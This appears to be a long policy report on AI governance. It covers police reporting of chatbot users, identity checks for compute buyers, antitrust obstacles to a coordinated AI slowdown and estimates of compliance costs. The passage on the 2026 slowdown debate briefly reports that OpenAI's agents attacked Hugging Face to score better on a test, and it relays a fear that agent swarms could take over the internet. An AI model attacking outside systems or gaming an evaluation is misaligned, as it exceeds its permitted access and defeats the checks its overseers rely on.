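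Estimates of how many bank reports are useful depend on how "useful" is defined. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and reported in 2018 that the police had followed up a median of 4 percent of their reports. The banks wanted lighter rules, and the figure leaves out investigators who searched the reports without contacting the bank. In Europe, the police agency Europol estimated in 2017 that investigators pursued about 10 percent. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies and found that over 72 percent had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. These findings are compatible, because a large database can be valuable even if most of its reports are never used.

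Banks file so many reports partly because they can face huge fines for failing to report, while the law protects them from lawsuits by customers they have reported. AI developers could face the same imbalance. British Columbia is suing OpenAI over a shooter whom the company did not report, whereas harmless users may never find out that the company reported them.

Banks also avoid trouble by dropping customers. GAO estimated in 2018 that 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported difficulties with their banks. Software companies can do the same. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his son's infection for a doctor, because its software flagged the picture as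 child abuse. The police cleared him, but he did not get the account back. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but appeals help only if the reviewers are willing to reverse mistakes.

The comparison with bank reporting probably understates how much privacy AI users would lose. A bank report contains payments, while a conversation may reveal an illness, an affair or a fantasy the user would never act on. Mass shooters are also much rarer than money launderers, so a larger share of reports would be false alarms. Police have to act on a threat of violence within hours, whereas they can leave a bank report in a database until other evidence turns up.

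### Identity checks on buyers of computing power

Banks must also check who their customers are, and some governance proposals would extend this to companies that rent out computing power. The purpose is to stop a hostile government or criminal group from training a dangerous model on rented chips under a false name. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train powerful models. Two years later it had not issued a final rule.

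This conflict with privacy is easier to contain than the others, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips and few individuals rent that many. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the risks of controlling computing power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing out of the rules. A check that starts at a thousand chips would affect some companies and universities but not a student with a rented machine.

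The paper also acknowledges that the exemption has a drawback. Some specialised models with dangerous abilities need little computing power, so their makers would fall below the limit. Determined buyers could also use a front company, as money launderers do, so checking names would not reveal who is training the model. To find that out, a cloud provider would have to look at the work itself. Sastry and colleagues suggest *privacy-preserving workload monitoring*, which would reveal what kind of work the chips are doing without exposing the customer's data.

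### Designs that reduce the conflict

Developers can study misuse without letting staff read individual conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool in which a model summarises each conversation without private details and software groups similar summaries. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam. For coordinated misuse, Clio comes close to a risk-superior move, since it can reveal patterns that someone reading single conversations would miss. It can't find a lone attacker, because the minimum group size that protects individuals also hides the attacker.

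A developer can also delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep suspicious ones for longer, as Anthropic does with its two-year period. This spares most users, but it relies on the software that flags conversations as suspicious. If the software misses an attacker, the evidence is deleted before anybody knows to look for it. In the invented example above, this approach would also keep the private conversations of 10,000 harmless people for years to keep those of 90 attackers.

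Cryptography makes it possible to test for bias without sharing records of people's ethnicity. Suppose a lender knows whom it refused and a statistics office knows the applicants' ethnicity. With *secure multi-party computation*, the two can calculate the refusal rate for each group while neither sees the other's records. An auditor could receive only the rates. Employers in Boston have used the technique to calculate pay gaps between men and women without revealing their payrolls. But the calculations must be chosen in advance, and the method can't detect whether the lender entered false data. An auditor who notices a strange result can't examine individual records to find out why. It is also unclear whether European regulators would accept that the method keeps the data from other parties, as the AI Act requires.

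The most promising idea for police referrals is to have someone outside the company decide when to make them. Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. These experts would have less reason than the company to over-report for fear of lawsuits or under-report for fear of losing users. If they also learned what the police found, they could work out how many referrals had been useful, something banks rarely learn about their own reports.

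But another group of strangers would read the conversations, and the review would take time that an imminent threat may not allow. The experts would also see only what the company sent them. They might have overruled OpenAI in June 2025, but they would not have known about the shooter's second account.

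## May rival AI companies agree to slow down for safety?

In 2026, antitrust law became an obstacle to slowing AI development, one of the best-known proposals for making AI safer. The heads of the leading American AI companies said publicly that the industry should move more slowly. Any of them could lawfully slow down alone, but an agreement to slow down together might be illegal.

AI companies want an agreement because slowing down alone is costly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each gain by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each earn $10 billion a year while racing and each expect to lose $4 billion a year from accidents the race causes, leaving $6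 billion. If both slowed down, each would earn $9 billion and lose $1 billion, leaving $8 billion. If only one slowed down, it would earn $5 billion, its rival would earn $13 billion, and each would lose $2.5 billion to accidents, leaving the slower company with $2.5 billion and the faster one with $10.5 billion. Each company therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, but when both race, each ends up with $6 billion instead of $8 billion.

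Companies that fix prices face the same dilemma and also escape it by agreeing with each other. A price-fixing cartel gains at its customers' expense, whereas the two developers gain from having fewer accidents. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an agreement is meant to prevent accidents or raise profits, because companies that agree to train new models less often also save a lot of money on computing.

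### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means that judges condemn them without asking about their effects. Rivals may not fix prices, share out customers or agree to limit production. The plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and the defendants may not argue that it did some good. Judges assess most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which has three steps:

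1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendants show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff shows that a milder agreement would have brought the same benefit.

When the harm is obvious, judges shorten the first step and ask the defendants for their justification at once.

A joint slowdown resembles a limit on production, but it limits how fast products improve rather than how many customers can buy them. The Supreme Court condemns outright only practices that judges know well, and few judges have seen an agreement like this one. They would probably start with the rule of reason or its shortened form. The outcome would depend on which benefits the companies are allowed to cite in the second step, when they justify the agreement.

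A private plaintiff who wins receives three times the loss, and each company in the agreement is liable for the whole sum. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot and a slowdown makes the service worth 5 percent less to them. Each loses $1 a month, and together they lose $240 million a year. The plaintiffs could collect three times that, $720 million, from a single company.

### The engineers who cited public safety

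The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Justice Department sued in 1972. The society replied that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, which would make buildings and bridges less safe.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an agreement to limit competition could not be defended on the ground that competition endangers the public, so it did not decide whether the danger was real. Justice John Paul Stevens called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He reasoned that Congress had chosen competition as the way to get good products, so judges could ask only whether an agreement promoted competition or suppressed it. An exception for dangerous goods and services would come close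 to repealing the Act. Judges in an antitrust case therefore may not compare the deaths on both sides, as they ordered EPA to do in the asbestos case. The Court took the same position in 2021, when it ruled against college sports authorities who had limited what colleges could offer athletes. It told them to take their case for special treatment to Congress.

The 1978 ruling still leaves room for some safety agreements, because they can promote competition. If developers use the same test of whether a model will help build a weapon, a bank can see which of two models is safer, and the developers have a reason to compete on safety. Stevens accepted that professional rules of ethics might also promote competition. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

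AI companies could not distinguish their case from the engineers' by arguing that a slowdown promotes competition because people will not buy from an industry they fear. The engineers could have said the same about clients who feared collapsing buildings. The Court's reasoning provides no exception for a danger much greater than a weak bridge, though a judge might be tempted to make one.

Judges also have reason to be suspicious of industries that cite safety. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings, feared competition from plastic. They and their allies recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against plastic conduit at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic in the association's model electrical code lost by 394 to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies.

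### From an essay to a lawsuit

Talk of a joint slowdown became serious in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's research institute published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors, and raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026), a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary.

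In the same month, news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score better on a test. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

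*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei conceded that some of the second step was "legally challenging" without government support. He wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

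The other companies answered quickly:

- **12 September:** Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably.
- **14 September:** Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting work.
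- **15 September:** Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.
- **18 September:** Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued all four companies in a federal court in California.

Officials in Washington were mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. On 15 September he questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company may sincerely want both, since it could favor rules for everyone and need permission to talk with its rivals until they take effect. But a company that wanted protection from its rivals might make the same requests, so the requests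 don't reveal the motive.

By October the companies had approached both Congress and the regulators about an exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which was much broader than the waiver for conversations described in Amodei's essay. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted a barrier against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

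In mid-September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to add such an exemption to the annual defence bill. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should pass an exemption.

Amodei has since put more weight on legislation and on acting alone. On 30 November he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.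 Neither step needs a rival's consent, so neither raises an antitrust problem by itself.

### What the subscribers have to prove

*Buist v. Anthropic* is still at an early stage, and class actions like it usually take longer than eleven weeks to reach a first ruling on whether they may go ahead. The subscribers want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the subscribers rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.

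The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they also accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object only to an agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly than they would under competition.

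An old film industry case would help anyone accusing AI companies of conspiring to slow down. In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, listing all eight as recipients on each letter. He asked them to make competing cinemas charge higher prices, and they largely complied. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed it among themselves. But in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy because each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan needed all of them. Amodei's essay was far more public than those letters, and he wrote that slowing down would work best if everyone did it.

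He also wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He thinks this makes a slowdown practical, but to an antitrust lawyer it sounds like a cartel. The subscribers don't need to prove bad intentions, and under the ruling in the engineers' case, good intentions would not protect the companies.

The companies' best defence is that they never agreed on a pace. Altman publicly matched the commitment to let in evaluators, but a company can do that and still work at full speed. None of the public replies set a date, a limit or a penalty. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to state facts that suggest an actual agreement, and rivals do not form one by voicing the same opinion or independently making the same choice. The subscribers present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating,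 but it fits just as well with Amodei holding back until coordination became legal.

On the public evidence, the companies seem to have the stronger argument. But the subscribers will want to see what the three companies discussed during their weeks of private contacts, and that could change the assessment. If the talks covered test methods, the subscribers' case is weak. If they covered training schedules or release dates, the companies would be in serious trouble.

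The subscribers would also have to prove a loss by showing that their chatbots are worse than they would have been without the slowdown. The improvements that a slowdown prevented are hard to measure, and Amodei predicted that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan.

The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if the companies controlled its safety through "private self-serving agreements". The friendly tone of the September announcements worried other critics too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. A slowdown could preserve its lead. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but also propose a way to structure safety talks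 until Washington shows more leadership. These critics mostly accept that AI companies may need to slow down, and object to the companies deciding among themselves how to do it.

### Carmakers who agreed not to be cleaner

Carmakers have twice faced antitrust action for jointly holding back cleaner technology. In the 1950s, American carmakers began sharing their patents on smog controls. The Justice Department later alleged that they had also agreed that no company would install a new device before the others. In 1964 the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers, the carmakers were able to fit their own to 1966 models. The department sued in January 1969 and settled that autumn. The companies admitted nothing but promised not to restrain one another's work on smog controls.

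The European case concerned AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. Cars that use more of it are cleaner but need a larger tank. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on tank sizes and assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel that only restricted technical development, without fixing prices or dividing up customers.

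The carmakers' cases show that rivals may not legally agree to hold back technical progress, and that technical cooperation can turn into a pact to do no more than the minimum. AI companies could be tempted in the same way, because safety work costs each of them money. But the cases don't show that a slowdown would do harm, because both agreements made the public less safe, whereas the AI companies say they want to make it safer.

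One safeguard is to let every participant do more than the agreement requires. A common test then sets a minimum level of safety. The European Commission allowed the carmakers to cooperate on a standard filler neck and on quality standards for AdBlue, which left them free to compete over cleaner exhaust. But the safeguard works less well for an agreement about speed. If every company must wait at least 14 days before using a new model in research, a company could wait longer but not start sooner, and the subscribers object to that limit on speed.

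### Cyber threats and washing machines

Governments have also allowed some cooperation between rivals. American companies were reluctant to warn one another about cyberattacks, partly because they feared antitrust suits. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that sharing threat information was unlikely to violate antitrust law if the sharing was properly designed. This information is technical, such as the signature of a piece of malicious software, and does not reveal prices or business plans.

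Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat information for security purposes, but kept the ban on using the exchange to fix prices or divide markets. The exemption had a ten-year term and lapsed for several weeks in the autumn of 2025 before Congress extended it for a few months.

AI companies could use this precedent to share much of what they want to share. A warning that a swarm of agents is breaking into servers in a certain way looks much like the threat information of 2015. The definition less easily covers a warning that a training method makes models deceive their testers, which might also reveal to rivals how a company builds its models. Neither the statement nor the Act supports a slowdown, since companies can share threat information without competing any less.

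Europe has a closer precedent for withdrawing a product. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among the makers of nearly all washing machines sold in Europe to stop making or importing the least efficient models. Buyers lost the cheapest machines, but the Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase costs, a comparison similar to the one American judges refuse to make.

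The Commission's 2023 guidance on sustainability agreements is more cautious. Companies may agree on a common standard if the process is open, nobody is forced to join, each company is free to go further, and they exchange no more sensitive information than they need. The standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants' combined market share is at most 20 percent. The leading AI companies would probably exceed that share, so a slowdown that holds back quality might fail this condition.

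Companies that fall outside these conditions can still defend an agreement by showing that it brings benefits, is necessary, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits and leaves some competition. A benefit to the wider public counts only if most of the product's buyers share in it. This helps AI companies, because chatbot users would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe like everyone else. But the companies would have to prove that the slowdown made a catastrophe less likely. The guidance was also written mainly for environmental and social goals, and it is unclear whether AI safety qualifies.

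Constantin observes that Europe has no authority that companies can ask for a waiver like the one Amodei wants. Since 2004, companies there have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements are legal. The Commission can issue informal guidance letters on new questions, but these do not bind the courts.

### Five ways to make cooperation lawful

The companies' proposals range from exchanging warnings to jointly stopping work, and no single legal tool suits all of them. A *conditional pause* here means a promise to stop training if a model crosses an agreed danger threshold.

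| | Sharing incidents | Common tests | Conditional pauses | Joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Usually lawful without business plans | Usually lawful if companies may go further | Risky | Very risky |
| Business review letter | Good fit | Good fit | Possible for a narrow plan | Unlikely |
| Agency guidance | Good fit | Good fit | Could explain which plans are safer | Could not make it lawful |
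| Statutory exemption | Full protection if covered | Full protection if covered | Only if Congress includes it | Only if Congress includes it |
| Government-run process | Reports go to an agency | Agency sets or approves tests | Agency orders the pause | Law or agency sets the speed limit |

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. For example, a federal statute guarantees that judges will assess joint research ventures and standards bodies under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the government, successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, rather than three times that amount. AI companies could develop tests together under this statute, but it does not protect an agreement to do less research.

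Legal risk can still deter companies from cooperating in ways that a judge would allow. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that it may deter joint testing, information sharing and pooling of resources. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, proposes that antitrust agencies promise to assess good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

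Companies can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The 2014 statement on cyber threats built on such a letter from 2000 to a research institute for electricity companies. The process can be slow, but during the Covid-19 pandemic the agencies promised answers within seven days. A letter does not stop private plaintiffs, so the four subscribers could sue over a plan even if the department had said it did not intend to.

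Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance or letters. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and published their answers without names, so the paper is a better guide to the range of opinion than to how common each view is. One expert thought that even the agencies might lack the power to weigh safety against competition, because of the engineers' case. Another noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Both arguments are stronger against a joint slowdown than against shared tests.

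Congress could pass a narrow exemption modelled on the 2015 Act, with an expiry date and a list of permitted subjects. Unlike guidance, it would protect companies from private suits. But if it covered a slowdown, four companies would decide how fast the whole industry moved, and no outsider would have to count what users lost by waiting. The exemption also would not bind a company that refused to join, so the dilemma would return if one rival kept racing.

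A government-run process avoids that weakness if the rules apply to everyone, but it needs legal authority. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices and said that officials had encouraged them. The Court held that officials' approval gave no immunity without authorisation from Congress. The nonbinding safety commitment of September 2026 therefore would not protect an agreement to slow down.

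One existing form of authorisation is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Participants have a defence against antitrust suits if they follow the rules. Officials must attend the meetings, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive method would achieve the same purpose. The government used the Act in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. Congress wrote it mainly to increase the production of goods, so using it to slow AI development would probably be challenged in court.

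In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human guidance, though he still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable". If Congress set such a limit, companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other, so antitrust law would no longer be an obstacle. Legislators could also consider the safety argument that judges must ignore, along with what users lose when better systems arrive later.

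## What do AI safety rules cost, and do they favour large companies?

Safety rules, including a speed limit set by Congress, would cost AI companies money. Opponents of AI regulation say that these costs are large and burden small companies most. Nearly all the evidence on cost consists of forecasts, which depend heavily on what the forecaster counts.

### California's official estimate

California's privacy agency has produced the most detailed forecast. Its new rules have applied since 1 January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025). Companies must assess the risks of some uses of personal data. They must also tell people when software will make an important decision about them, such as whether to give them a loan, and let them opt out or appeal to a person. Some companies also need a yearly cybersecurity audit.

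The agency hired outside economists to estimate the cost. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) multiplied hours by wages. After talking to people in the industry, they estimated that a company's first risk assessment would take 120 hours. At an average hourly wage of $56.40 for clerks, compliance officers and lawyers, that comes to $6,768. For automated decisions, they assumed a programmer would work four to six hours a day for 60 working days, which would cost $21,874 to $32,810.

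The 120 hours cover only the work that the new rules add. A full risk assessment takes several people months to complete, but Behnke and colleagues reasoned that existing law already required most of it. That is the correct way to measure a new rule's cost if companies were obeying the old law, but if many were not, those companies will spend far more than the estimate.

Behnke and colleagues put the first-year cost of the California Privacy Protection Agency's whole package of rules at $3.5 billion. The agency then narrowed the rules, for example by covering only software that replaces or largely replaces human judgment. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* lowers the estimated ten-year cost from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Part of that drop is an accounting change, because the agency decided that every company should already be following a recognised security framework and stopped counting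 30 percent of the audit hours for companies that weren't. Audits still make up 71 percent of the total. The rules on automated decisions cost $448 million over ten years, or about $8,600 a year for each of the 5,233 companies the agency expects them to cover.

The agency's estimate of the benefits is much harder to believe. It expects the package to prevent $282 billion of cybercrime losses over ten years, up from $186 billion before it weakened and delayed the audits. It expects to save $111 billion in 2037 alone, yet the FBI recorded only about $2.2 billion of losses to Californian victims in 2023. Many victims never report a crime, but that hardly explains a fiftyfold gap. *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), published by a business lobby in CalChamber Alert, cites a study's criticism that the agency overstated savings and understated costs. The criticism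 of the savings seems right. Even so, the package would cover its average yearly cost by preventing losses each year equal to a little over a fifth of those reported in 2023.

### Asking chatbots to be compliance officers

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) tested the official estimates of compliance hours by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how long the work would take. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published the results.

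| Hours per company | Risk assessment, first year | Risk assessment, each later year | Automated decisions, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official estimate | 120 | 18–36 | 240–360 |
| Claude and Grok | 400–580 | 150–240 | 450–730 |
| ChatGPT | 90–250 | 40–150 | 80–300 |

Rinehart concluded that officials probably underestimate the burden. All three chatbots gave higher estimates than officials for later years, and 18 hours seems low for a yearly review. But ChatGPT's first-year estimates overlap with the official ones or fall below them. The chatbots' estimates also don't come from experience of complying with rules, and they may cover the whole task where the official ones cover only the added work.

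Rinehart also calculated ten-year totals from the official figures, but they look about ten times too high. He put risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. The official figures are $207 million for the first year and $31 million to $62 million for each later year, or less than $0.8 billion over ten years. His $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions should be about $2 billion to $3 billion.

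His general distrust of official estimates has better support. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

### Europe's €31 billion

In 2021, while the EU was still drafting its AI Act, Mueller forecast in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that a small or mid-sized company with a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund.

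Mueller used figures that CEPS, a Brussels research institute, had calculated for the European Commission. CEPS (2021) replied that he had got them wrong. The expensive item was a *quality management system*, the written procedures a company uses to check its own products. CEPS had estimated that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, but only a company without one would pay the full sum.

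According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left this cost out because, they said, most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures. That is probably true of companies that make medical scanners but not of start-ups that sell hiring software. Mueller thought the dispute depended on how many systems would count as high-risk, which nobody could know from a draft.

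The Commission called the €31 billion figure flawed, but Mueller's centre stood by it, Tech Monitor reported. The figure is still cited, including in the title of a Parliament Magazine opinion piece, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which put the initial cost for some 50-person companies at €320,000 to €600,000. The industry lobby DIGITALEUROPE estimates that the whole Act will cost about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. That is roughly half of Mueller's yearly average.

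### What frontier developers pay

California requires an economic assessment for major agency regulations but not for laws the legislature passes, so SB 53 came without one. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also seem to have no official estimate of companies' costs. The closest figures are for other proposals.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest duties on general-purpose models that the EU was then considering. Compliance would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model, or $0.7 million to $13.4 million for a $1 billion model. The Future Society, a nonprofit, used the result to argue for stricter rules.

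Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models file quarterly reports. It expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on them, or 333 hours each. Industry groups called this far too low, and Rinehart cites one chief executive who expected a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Even the higher figure is tiny for a leading developer. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, a rate at which it took in $815,500 about every seven minutes.

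Testing costs more than filing reports, but a developer with Anthropic's revenue could hire 100 people at $500,000 each to work only on compliance for less than 0.1 percent of that revenue. The same staff would cost a company with revenue of $500 million 10 percent of its revenue. For the largest developers, any delay to a release would probably cost far more than the paperwork.

The people behind these estimates mostly had a stake in the answer:

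| Estimate | Who produced it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's rules, final version | The agency that wrote them, building on work by economists it had hired | $4.8 billion over ten years |
| Rinehart | A free-market think tank | Up to several times the official hours |
| Mueller | A think tank with technology companies among its funders | €31 billion over five years |
| CEPS | A research institute working for the European Commission | €193,000–€330,000 for a new quality management system |
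| DIGITALEUROPE | The technology industry's lobby | €3.3 billion a year |
| The Future Society | A nonprofit that wanted stricter rules | 0.07–1.34 percent of investment in a model |

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of the 17 researchers who wrote a widely read article asking for strong evidence before strict AI rules had business ties that the article did not list. Accidents that safety rules prevent are much harder to count than hours spent on compliance, and Casper and colleagues also warn that policymakers neglect effects that are hard to measure.

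### What the GDPR did to small companies

A quality management system costs much the same for a company of any size. At €330,000, it would take 16.5 percent of a year's revenue from a company that earns €2 million and 0.0165 percent from one that earns €2 billion. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a yearly cost of $16,377 for a small business and $20,431 for a typical one, although the small business has much less income.

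The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, let economists measure how such costs affect a market. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. They concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and halved the number of new apps in the following quarters. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so having fewer of them also means fewer hits. The researchers estimated that the law would cut the value users get from apps by about a third in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy.

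In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that one week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer outside suppliers of advertising, visitor statistics and similar tools for visitors from the EU. Websites mostly dropped small suppliers and kept Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. The overall increase in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

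The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems could work in a similar way. A hospital that is responsible for the AI it uses has reason to buy from a large, well-known supplier with extensive documentation. Like the GDPR, the Act also applies to many small companies.

The evidence is much less informative about laws on frontier models. Those laws cover perhaps a dozen companies, and the cost of chips had already kept most others out of that market. The app study also measures the effect of a law that made some business models unprofitable, because many free apps made their money by selling data. A duty to publish a safety framework doesn't make any company's business model unprofitable.

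### Who is exempt

Legislators have tried to spare small companies by writing size thresholds into the frontier laws. SB 53 applies only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also earned more than $500 million in the previous year. New York's amended act uses the same two tests. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, 10²⁵ calculations, and it has no revenue test.

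A threshold removes most of the burden on small companies but, like the exemption for small buyers of computing power, misses small models that are dangerous. Training methods also improve, so a model below the threshold today may be as capable as one that was above it two years earlier. Revenue is a good guide to which companies can afford the paperwork but an especially poor guide to danger. California's privacy rules have a lower threshold, and up to 27,659 of the 52,326 companies they cover may be small businesses.

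Critics of Anthropic think safety rules help the company. In August 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of *regulatory capture*, which means getting the government to write rules that serve the regulated company. He said Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only it can easily meet, and so drives start-ups and freely shared models out of the market. He also said an AI agency would work like a DMV, the state office that issues American driving licences, with long queues of models waiting for approval.

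Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the largest developers and give smaller ones an advantage. He pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or low spending on training, Kahn reports. He also said that AI concentrates economic power in any case, because powerful models need so much computing.

Amodei has the better case on the laws now in force. SB 53 covers Anthropic and its main rivals but almost no start-ups. Sacks's objection is stronger against mandatory approval before release. Waiting for approval hurts a newcomer with one model and little cash more than an incumbent that can keep selling its previous model. The text of a rule is better evidence of regulatory capture than guesses about why companies asked for it.

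Kahn compares AI companies with restaurants. Large chains probably cope with food safety rules more easily than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars.

### Publishing model weights

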